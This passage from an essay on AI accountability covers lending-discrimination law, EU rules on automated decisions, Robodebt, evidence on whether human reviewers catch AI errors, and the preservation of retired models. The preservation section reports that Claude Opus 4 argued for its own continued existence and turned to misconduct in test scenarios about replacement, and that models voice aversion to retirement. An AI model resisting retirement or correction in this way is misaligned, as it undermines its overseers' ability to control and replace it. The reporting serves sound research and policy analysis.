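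Finding that kind of unfairness takes statistics. Regulation B long recognised disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately affects a protected group without sufficient justification. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the bureau published a rule in April 2026 that expressly removed this test from the regulation, effective 21 July. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objects that the test had been there since 1977 and that Congress, the courts and the bureau itself had consistently supported it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's new reading of the Act.

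In 2025 the bureau had named the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as one of the agencies sharing its enforcement work. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the FTC also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. States can still act under their own laws. The law firm Steptoe points to New Jersey, which has adopted rules on disparate impact, and to Massachusetts, whose attorney general reached a settlement with a student lender partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Steptoe advises lenders to expect the legal risk to move to the states and to private lawsuits.

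The technical problem also remains. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used to assess borrowers can act as proxies for unfair lending, much as other answers on the Indian form could stand in for a surname. A careful builder would therefore keep testing for differences between groups even where no federal agency asks for the results.

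### Automated decisions in European law

European law comes closer to requiring a human fallback. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

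Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on what "solely" means, because a bank can always have a clerk sign off on the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A company that supplies scores can therefore fall under Article 22 even though it never approves or refuses anybody. Adding a human reviewer who nearly always follows the score may not be enough to take the decision outside Article 22.

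In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what people can find out about automated credit decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it showed her indicated very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal. This explanation gave her little basis for contesting the decision.

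An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the applicant to receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of other people's scores for comparison. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, mentions that it can help to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an applicant might learn that the lender would have approved the contract if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one.

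Such an explanation is more useful than a bare list of reasons, but the person still has to trust that it is true. The court therefore requires a company relying on trade secrets to show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This lets someone independent compare the explanation with the system. But the process can be too slow to be a good fallback for someone who needs a phone now. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, and more than five years later the woman was still trying to get that decision enforced.

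The European Union's AI Act requires builders to do more of the work before they sell a system. It classifies assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so it regulates Bryson and Kime's card software less strictly than a loan model. Builders of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine their training data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it.

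The Act also requires, where appropriate, that a person be able to stop such a system in a safe state. In a factory this might mean cutting the power. If a bank switches off its credit model, however, applications will keep arriving. Staff who normally review 5% of cases would have to decide all of them, 20 times their usual number. The power cut in San Francisco overloaded Waymo's remote assistants in a similar way. A bank would therefore need a simpler scoring rule in reserve, or a way to put urgent applications first.

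Builders now have until 2 December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as *The National Law Review* (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until the new date, the GDPR's rights to an explanation and to human intervention remain the main Europe-wide safeguards specific to automated credit decisions. These rights help people who complain, which most people refused credit probably never do.

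### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved welfare payments rather than loans, but it is a clear example of automated decisions about money without a working check or appeal. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It involved no machine learning. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period, such as a year. The program spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

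Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. They earn A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would wrongly count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when they claimed benefits, a total of A$13,000.

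The government asked people to explain such discrepancies. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, it could treat the average as correct and demand repayment. Missing information therefore counted against the person. In Westinghouse's brake, by contrast, a loss of pressure stops the train. A fail-safe version of Robodebt would have raised no debt until someone had evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight. Staff had previously looked into discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for records, but they managed only about 20,000 cases a year, roughly the number of notices the automated scheme sent out in a week.

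People could appeal to a tribunal, and from 2017 some of its members ruled that averages alone did not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings without challenging them in a higher court but continued averaging for everyone else, so an appeal could correct one person's debt without correcting the rule that had produced it. The government conceded that such debts were unlawful only in November 2019, after one of the people affected had taken it to the Federal Court. Its own lawyers had raised doubts in 2014, before the scheme started.

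When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Two mothers had told the commission about sons who killed themselves after learning of their debts. By the commission's figures, the scheme cost about A$971 million and saved about A$406 million, a net loss of about A$565 million.

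The commission recommended that the government tell people when it automates decisions about them, explain in plain language how the process works and give them a clear way to seek a review. It also wanted the government to make its business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. This would have been especially useful for Robodebt, because an expert could have recognised the flaw in averaging from the rule alone.

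## Does human oversight catch the errors it is meant to catch?

Many safeguards for AI depend on human oversight, meaning that a person can check, correct or stop what an AI system does. For example, a loan officer reviews a bank's doubtful applications, a remote assistant tells a driverless taxi whether it can cross a junction, and a user approves a coding agent's command before it runs. A person who checks an output has to notice when it is wrong. Correcting it also requires a better answer and the power to impose it. Stopping the system works only if the person acts in time and the system has a safe state to stop in.

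The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's oversight rule, which requires builders to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it, and halt the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

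Article 14 also requires builders to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), the bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. The requirement is modest, since someone can know about a bias and still have it. It is also hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people often disagree about what the right decision was, for example about what counts as fair in hiring. That makes it difficult to prove that a machine unduly influenced the reviewer, and expert testimony may be the only way to try.

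### Advice on loans and jobs

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested in 2023 whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the three-step experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game with real money.

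The researchers then trained models to predict how applicants would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and they favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind of model they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

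Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. Advice from the generic models shifted the professionals' choices against women and Italians. With the fair models, the bias against men disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the discriminatory advice.

The result for nationality is clearer than the one for gender. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, describes the generic models as partly cancelling an existing preference for women. The shift from favouring women to favouring men occurred mainly among male professionals.

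The professionals adopted some of the models' prejudice but also ignored much of their useful advice, so automation bias alone does not explain the result. Even when a model rated one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Bankers who lent 100 points got back 109 on average without AI and 110 with the generic model, but would have got 120 by always following its advice. The study did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, so this advantage may be overstated.

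The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that awareness is enough. The warning did not make people warier of the generic models than of the fair ones, and they rated the two as equally fair. The warning may still have had some effect, but the experiment could not test this because no group used the generic models without it. How much people said they relied on the AI also did not predict how often they followed it, so a company cannot find out how well its reviewers work by asking them.

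These results fit older evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assumed people could do this job, but most of the evidence suggested they could not.

### Doctors and wrong advice

In medical experiments, people have trusted machines too much. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions,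 but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

The figures show how much a wrong suggestion can change the judgement of someone who could have read the image correctly alone. They do not show how often this happens to radiologists at work, because a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably soon lose its users' trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar effect in another simulated study, with 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

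Doctors also miss errors in text. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which researchers had planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and were about as good at spotting missing information as at spotting false statements.

The radiologists relied on the machine too much, while the JRC's professionals relied on it too little. One likely reason is that the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions, while the professionals never learned whether the advice was good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. A builder therefore cannot predict from the general literature whether reviewers will accept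 too much or too little of a system's advice, and has to test them on the actual system.

### Approving commands

Users of coding agents can face a long series of requests for permission to take an action, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone does not show that users review carelessly, because most of the commands are presumably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

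Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check that uses a model to screen each command blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. Using both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, so human review of every command would have added almost nothing to the automated check. Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern with separately written programs, where a second check was worth less than its own success rate suggested.

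Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with the automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. But many real users have stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The comparison supports Anthropic's decision to stop relying on routine approvals, but it gives less reason to trust the automated check by itself, which still let through about one in nine dangerous commands.

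### How review can make things worse

A reviewer who catches a fair number of a system's errors can still make decisions worse overall by overriding right answers. Suppose a system gets 5% of cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects 40% of those errors but wrongly overrides 4% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 cases, the system gets 50 wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of these but spoils 38 of the 950 right answers, which raises the total to 68 errors, or 6.8%.

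The reviewer does harm here because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. If the system's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and changes a share *s* of its right answers to wrong ones, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*. Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. With the figures above, the reviewer would have to change fewer than about 2.1% of right answers to wrong ones, or correct more than 76% of errors, for review to help.

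The same reviewer could be valuable with a worse system:

| System's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 15.2% |

Human review makes decisions worse when the system's error rate falls below about 9%. A company that introduced review for an early, unreliable model might therefore do harm by keeping it after the model improves. A reviewer who approves everything would leave the error rate at 5%, but would add cost and delay and give everyone else the impression that somebody had checked the decisions.

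This calculation counts all mistakes equally. The review is still worth having if each error the reviewer corrects is more than 1.9 times as bad as each one they introduce, because the 20 corrections then outweigh the 38 new mistakes. That could easily be true for missed cancers. It is less obvious for loans, where a reviewer's own prejudice may decide who is wrongly refused.

Reviewers also need time. Someone who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each. In that time a loan officer could read the score and perhaps glance at the form, but could hardly phone the applicant. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green told the *Financial Times* that people who oversee algorithms are on a tight schedule and have many cases to review.

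Referring only the doubtful cases to a reviewer helps with both problems. Suppose the model refers the 10% of cases it is least confident about, and these include half of its errors. Out of 1,000 cases, the reviewer sees 100, of which 25 are wrong. Even with no improvement in skill, the reviewer corrects ten errors and spoils three right answers, so the total number of errors falls from 50 to 43. A reviewer who had 400 cases a day now has 40, with 12 minutes for each, and would probably do better. The other 25 errors never reach a person, so the cases the model decided alone still need audits.

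### Who gets the blame

When a reviewer approves a harmful decision, there is an identifiable person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2016) studied accidents involving complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

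Matthias worried that learning machines would leave nobody who could fairly be blamed, and Elish's concern is that people will blame somebody anyway. The loan officer with 72 seconds per case could easily be blamed in this way. The bank can say that a trained employee approved each refusal, and the builder can say that its software only gave advice. Both statements would be true, but the officer chose neither the caseload nor the design of the screen.

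Green goes further in his criticism and thinks oversight policies can help governments adopt faulty algorithms by promising a human check that does not work. A reviewer who had the time, evidence and power to stop a bad decision, but did not bother to look, still deserves some of the blame. Article 26 helps ensure that reviewers have these things, since an operator who gives a reviewer no real authority breaks the law. But the people who designed the system and set the workload are usually best able to prevent the failure. A builder who knows from testing that reviewers miss most errors, and relies on them anyway, has not met the duty to make the system fail safely.

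### When oversight works

People do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. Green noted an exception to the poor record in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff were less likely to follow an algorithm's risk score when it was wrong. The Parliament Magazine mentions human operators who stepped in when their autonomous car was getting into danger. The evidence suggests that the success of oversight depends on the conditions in which people work, and it does not justify giving up on oversight.

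One important condition for catching errors is that the reviewer knows something the model does not. Child-welfare staff may know things about a family that a score leaves out, and a driver can see the road. The professionals in the JRC experiment had only the facts given to the models, and without AI they did no better than random selection. They told interviewers that they could judge individual cases and "soft" qualities better than an AI could, but the experiment gave them no chance to show this, so its results may not fully apply to loan officers who meet their customers. Research on lending by HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found human judgement most useful in ambiguous cases.

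Reviewers also need a quick way to check the machine's work. Explanations can make people rely on AI even more, but *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives an encouraging example. Courts can rule against people who do not respond to a debt claim, and someone has to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. An AI assistant helped reviewers do this by supplying citations they could look up in the papers. It raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter, and reduced their errors about the debtor's address by 48%.

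Giving reviewers more time helps only if they use it to think. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all requests to run commands, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans may be more open to disagreement than commands, but they also come up less often and give the reader something to assess, which suggests that builders should ask for fewer and larger decisions. Builders can also ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's. This reduces over-reliance, but it takes time and would be impractical for hundreds of routine commands. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI-assisted social science by having researchers approve each stage of an analysis before anyone can see the results that depend on it.

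Reviewers need real as well as formal authority to override an AI. The JRC held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, who generally saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer advice on when to override an AI. A reviewer in this position might spot a discriminatory recommendation and still approve it, because it matches what the company seems to want. Employers who want reviewers to override the AI have to say so, and must not punish them for the extra time this takes.

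Finally, someone has to measure whether the review works. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Practice alone may not be enough. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how it worked.

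A company can measure its reviewers by planting known errors among ordinary cases, as Anthropic and Biro's team did, and counting how many they catch. It should plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 40 out of 100, the true rate probably lies between about 30% and 50%, but eight out of 20 would be consistent with anything from about 20% to 60%. The company also needs to count how many right answers reviewers change to wrong ones, and to compare the final decisions with those the system would have made alone. Johannes Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW that if such tests show that human oversight fails to prevent harm or makes it worse, nobody should rely on it. The builder would then have to limit what the system can do without a reviewer's help, or not use it for that job.

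## Which AI systems should be preserved, and for whose sake?

A builder who takes a system out of use must decide what to do with it. Deleting it is easy and removes some risks. The builder could instead keep a backup, a copy from which someone can restore the system soon after a loss. Preservation goes further and means keeping the system usable or open to study for decades after it stops being a product. Bryson and Kime's writings give three reasons for keeping AI systems: their cultural value, their users' attachment to them, and the wish to spare people a choice between saving a machine and saving a life. These reasons concern different people and often apply to different systems.

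Bryson and Kime argue from cultural value that if it is wrong to burn books, it is wrong to destroy a machine that "retains and communicates the same kinds of information". This duty mainly protects future readers and historians. But publishers pulp unsold books all the time, and few people object because other copies exist. Book burning is shocking because someone is trying to keep a work from its readers. The duty is therefore to preserve the work rather than every copy, and one safe copy may be enough. Much of what a language model can repeat also comes from books and web pages that still exist. But if the model's last copy were destroyed, we would lose the way it responded, which is evidence of what millions of people read when they asked a machine for advice.

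The "right to autosave" in the HAL code is for the sake of living users. Bryson did not extend it to cases where a company closes or replaces its product, which is now a common way for people to lose an artificial companion.

Even a robot that nobody loves or admires can be worth backing up for the sake of humans. Bryson wanted a robot's memories copied continuously to another site and its body mass-produced, so that nobody in a burning building would "hesitate an instant" between saving a robot and saving a human. This works only if the people in the building know about the backup, so it depends on the duty to educate users.

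### Is a copy a replacement?

Bryson and Kime compare the *Mona Lisa* with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Guarding the only *Mona Lisa* uses money that could go to medicine or food, while Darwin's book exists in so many copies that losing one hardly matters. They argue that AI is like the book because people can copy every part of it. Even when a system has learned from events that cannot be repeated, its builders could "normally" save the result. They sum this up as "Replicability is replaceability" and conclude that people can favour humans over machines with a clear conscience.

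Something that can be copied is replaceable only if somebody has made a copy, somebody has the means to run it, and it includes whatever people valued. An artificial companion may consist of a model, a record of past conversations, instructions that define its character, and a service that makes these work together. Builders have often kept some of these and withdrawn others:

| What happened | What users still had | What they lost |
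|---|---|---|
| Sony stopped repairing its original Aibo robot dogs | Any robot that still worked | A manufacturer able to mend it |
| The maker of Moxie, a robot for children, closed | The robot's body | The online service behind its conversation |
| Chai, a chatbot app, experimentally limited visible history to 14 days | The characters | Older conversations, which some users liked to reread and resume |
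| OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Their past conversations | The model that had written half of them |

Whether a copy counts as a replacement also depends on the user. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, many of the 58 users in a study by the communication researcher Jaime Banks tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. But one ChatGPT user, whose companion was named Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of an online community, quotes someone who knew of others who had moved their companions to GPT-5 but thought moving their own was almost impossible.

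Bryson and Kime could reply that too little was copied in all of these cases. With the old model, the conversations and a working service, Rui would presumably be back. This is a good reply, but it means that software is replaceable only if its builders plan and pay to make it so, whereas the slogan implies that all software is replaceable.

The payment matters because storing a model costs far less than running it. A model with a trillion weights, the numbers it learned in training, takes up two terabytes if each weight needs two bytes, so it would fit on one hard drive. Keeping it available to the public requires expensive chips for as long as anyone might want it. A company therefore has to choose between running an old model and using the chips for something else, even though a backup means nobody has to choose between saving the model and saving a person from a fire. Bryson and Kime's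 point about the money spent on the *Mona Lisa* applies to AI after all.

### Robots that outlived their services

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies when Sony ended repairs for its original Aibo robot dog. Some of the ceremonies took place at a Buddhist temple, and an independent repair firm then used parts from the broken robots to fix others. To keep their particular dogs, the owners needed spare parts and someone who knew how to fit them, rather than a museum. Sony could have made these repairs easier by releasing its designs.

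Later robots depended on their makers even when nothing was broken. In 2019 Jibo, a talking household robot that had cost about $900, played its owners a farewell message because its servers were about to be shut down. Moxie's maker, Embodied, closed in late 2024 after a funding round collapsed. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cagiltay and colleagues, which found that the sudden end left families with substantial emotional and technical burdens. The paper compares 30 changes that companies made to AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026, eleven of which had commercial or organisational causes.

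Embodied tried to keep its robots working by releasing OpenMoxie, free software that lets a family run a replacement server on a home computer. This is much better than nothing, but the family has to set up the server and still needs an outside company's language model. Probably only a minority of the parents who bought the toy for a child can do this.

A company that has run out of money will struggle to keep promises about backup, so it would have to prepare while it still has funds. For example, it could leave the server software with an independent custodian who must release it if the company fails. Business customers often demand this arrangement, known as escrow, for ordinary software. A child's parents lack that bargaining power, so the builder would have to offer escrow without being asked.

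### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users, then restored it within days for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and preferred the older model's warmth. In the same notice, dated 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share was small partly because only subscribers could choose the model, and with hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, it could still mean several hundred thousand people.

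Sources disagree about whether software developers kept access to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could still use it through the company's programming interface, while *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that this access also ended in February. The two sources probably mean different versions. Developers had a choice of versions, as Wu points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), and on 17 February OpenAI removed the one that matched the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left dated from November 2024, and the model had changed since then. OpenAI may well still hold the later version, but when Wu wrote, nobody outside the company could use it.

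*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from only 381 accounts that used the protest's hashtag, #keep4o, over nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Wu's collection has 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. Of the 27,560 posts in it that made a specific demand, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o and 46% wanted the company to explain its decisions or answer for them. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently.

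The exact percentages are uncertain, since Wu sorted the posts with another OpenAI model and has not finished checking its reliability. Both collections also come only from people who joined a protest. But the difference between 42% and 3.5% is large enough to suggest that most of these users wanted to keep talking to GPT-4o, which a copy in storage would not let them do. Shortly before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that a few were trying to build their own versions.

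Some evidence suggests that such losses do harm. Do and colleagues compared seven million Reddit posts and comments from before and after 19 of the changes they had collected. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several of these effects were worse when a change removed something that had sustained the relationship, or when the company gave little help with the transition. The averages probably exaggerate the effect of a typical update, because the researchers included most kinds of change only if users were known to have reacted badly. The researchers also measured what communities wrote, not the health of individuals. Even so, a rise in suicidal expression is serious enough that builders should plan for it.

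Users' attachment to a model doesn't by itself oblige its builder to keep it running. If it did, a company whose product was warm enough to win people's devotion could be unable to correct or retire it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who regards this as a safety problem in itself, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers whether attachment keeps systems in service longer than is technically sensible. Builders can make a model's retirement easier to bear. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described by Do's team, people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended. OpenAI gave no real notice in August 2025 and about two weeks' notice in 2026. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one.

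### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) goes further than anything in the HAL code. The company promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of any later model it uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, retirement may affect the models' welfare, and some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic called the welfare reason the most speculative.

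Preventing bad behaviour is a new reason to preserve models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence and turned to misconduct when the scenario left no acceptable way to secure it. Bryson's league would have forbidden members to build anything with good reason to fear its own death. Keeping a model's weights makes its retirement less final, and so removes some of that reason. But the promise to keep them makes a model safer only if it changes how the model behaves, and Anthropic has not shown that it does. The company also says that preventing bad behaviour depends partly on training.

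Anthropic interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences it expresses, but does not commit to acting on them. In a trial of this process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users who valued a retiring model, and the company published a page of guidance for them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can ask for access. The company also gave it a newsletter for its essays. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for this treatment because many users and staff loved its character and researchers found it interesting, but did not promise the same for other models.

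Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists six more models that the company retired between February and August 2026. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, was in service for a year. Requests to a retired model fail, though Anthropic hopes to make past models public again "at some point". So far, it has promised to store all its models but has kept only one accessible after retirement.

The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise also lasts only as long as the company. He proposed that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights if it fails. Moxie's owners faced a similar problem when the robot's maker shut down. Since storage is cheap, this is probably the most useful improvement Anthropic could make to its promise.

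In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) objects to deprecation for the models' sake. She reports that older Claude models express a strong aversion to being retired and newer ones much less, but she suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. If so, their calm would be a symptom of damage. That might be true, but an argument that treats both distress and calm as signs of mistreatment needs independent evidence of the damage. A model's statements about its retirement also depend heavily on how its builder trained it. While nobody knows whether these models are moral patients, keeping their weights is an inexpensive precaution that lets later generations correct a mistake.

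### Who decides what is worth keeping?

Builders currently decide which systems to preserve. Anthropic kept the model its staff and customers liked best, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after strong protests from users. Popularity alone is a poor guide because it favours systems with articulate fans over those few people would campaign to save, such as programs that refuse people loans.

Librarians and archivists have more experience of this problem. UNESCO's *Charter on the Preservation of the Digital Heritage*, which its member states adopted in 2003, counts software as part of that heritage. It says that selection should be based mainly on significance and lasting cultural, scientific, evidential or other value, and that those who select should follow published principles and be accountable for their decisions. It gives priority to material that began in digital form, since there may be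 no other version. The charter is not binding, but it encourages countries to have publishers deposit digital works with libraries and archives, as many already require for books.

An archive of AI would have to leave out most systems, because builders and users produce many slightly different versions of the same models. Other archives are selective too. The US National Archives keeps only 1% to 3% of the records the federal government creates. The Library of Congress tried to collect every public post on Twitter, then announced in 2017 that it would keep only a selection.

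The charter's criteria can be turned into questions about an AI system:

- Did many people rely on it, or did it change how they worked or lived?
- Did it make decisions that someone may later need to examine?
- Could researchers learn something from it that they could not learn from its successors?
- Would anything be lost that no other copy or record preserves?

GPT-4o easily qualifies on the first of these, and Wu's findings suggest that an archive should keep the version people actually used as well as the last dated version. A lender should keep its scoring model at least until the people it refused can no longer bring a claim. The Robodebt commission wanted independent experts to be able to examine the government's algorithms, which is possible only if the government still has them. A controller at one sewage plant may need only a recent backup. A single Moxie matters greatly to the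 child who uses it, so its builder owes that child a working service or a considerate ending. Individual units hardly matter to historians, so the builder owes an archive only one good example of the product.

A builder should not decide alone which AI systems to preserve and for whose sake, because it may prefer to discard a system that embarrassed it. National libraries, researchers and representatives of the people a system affected could share the decision. They would need to decide early, since a model may be retired a year after its release.

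### The case for deletion

Keeping a system can wrong the people whose data went into it. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, including personal details. The GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but removing one person's data from a trained model is much harder than deleting it from a database. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that a regulator may, where necessary, order a company to erase an unlawfully developed model.

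The US Federal Trade Commission has already required companies to delete AI models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts and used some customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The company had to delete the photos and any models it had built with them. In 2022 the makers of Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent, accepted similar terms. If the companies had been required to delete only the data, they could have kept any models built with it.

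Copyright holders have asked for the same remedy. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of models that incorporated its articles. The case for destruction depends largely on whether a model contains copies of its training material. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics in a way that counted as reproduction, while a London court held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy. The laws and models differed, so both courts could be right. In its $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but not its models.

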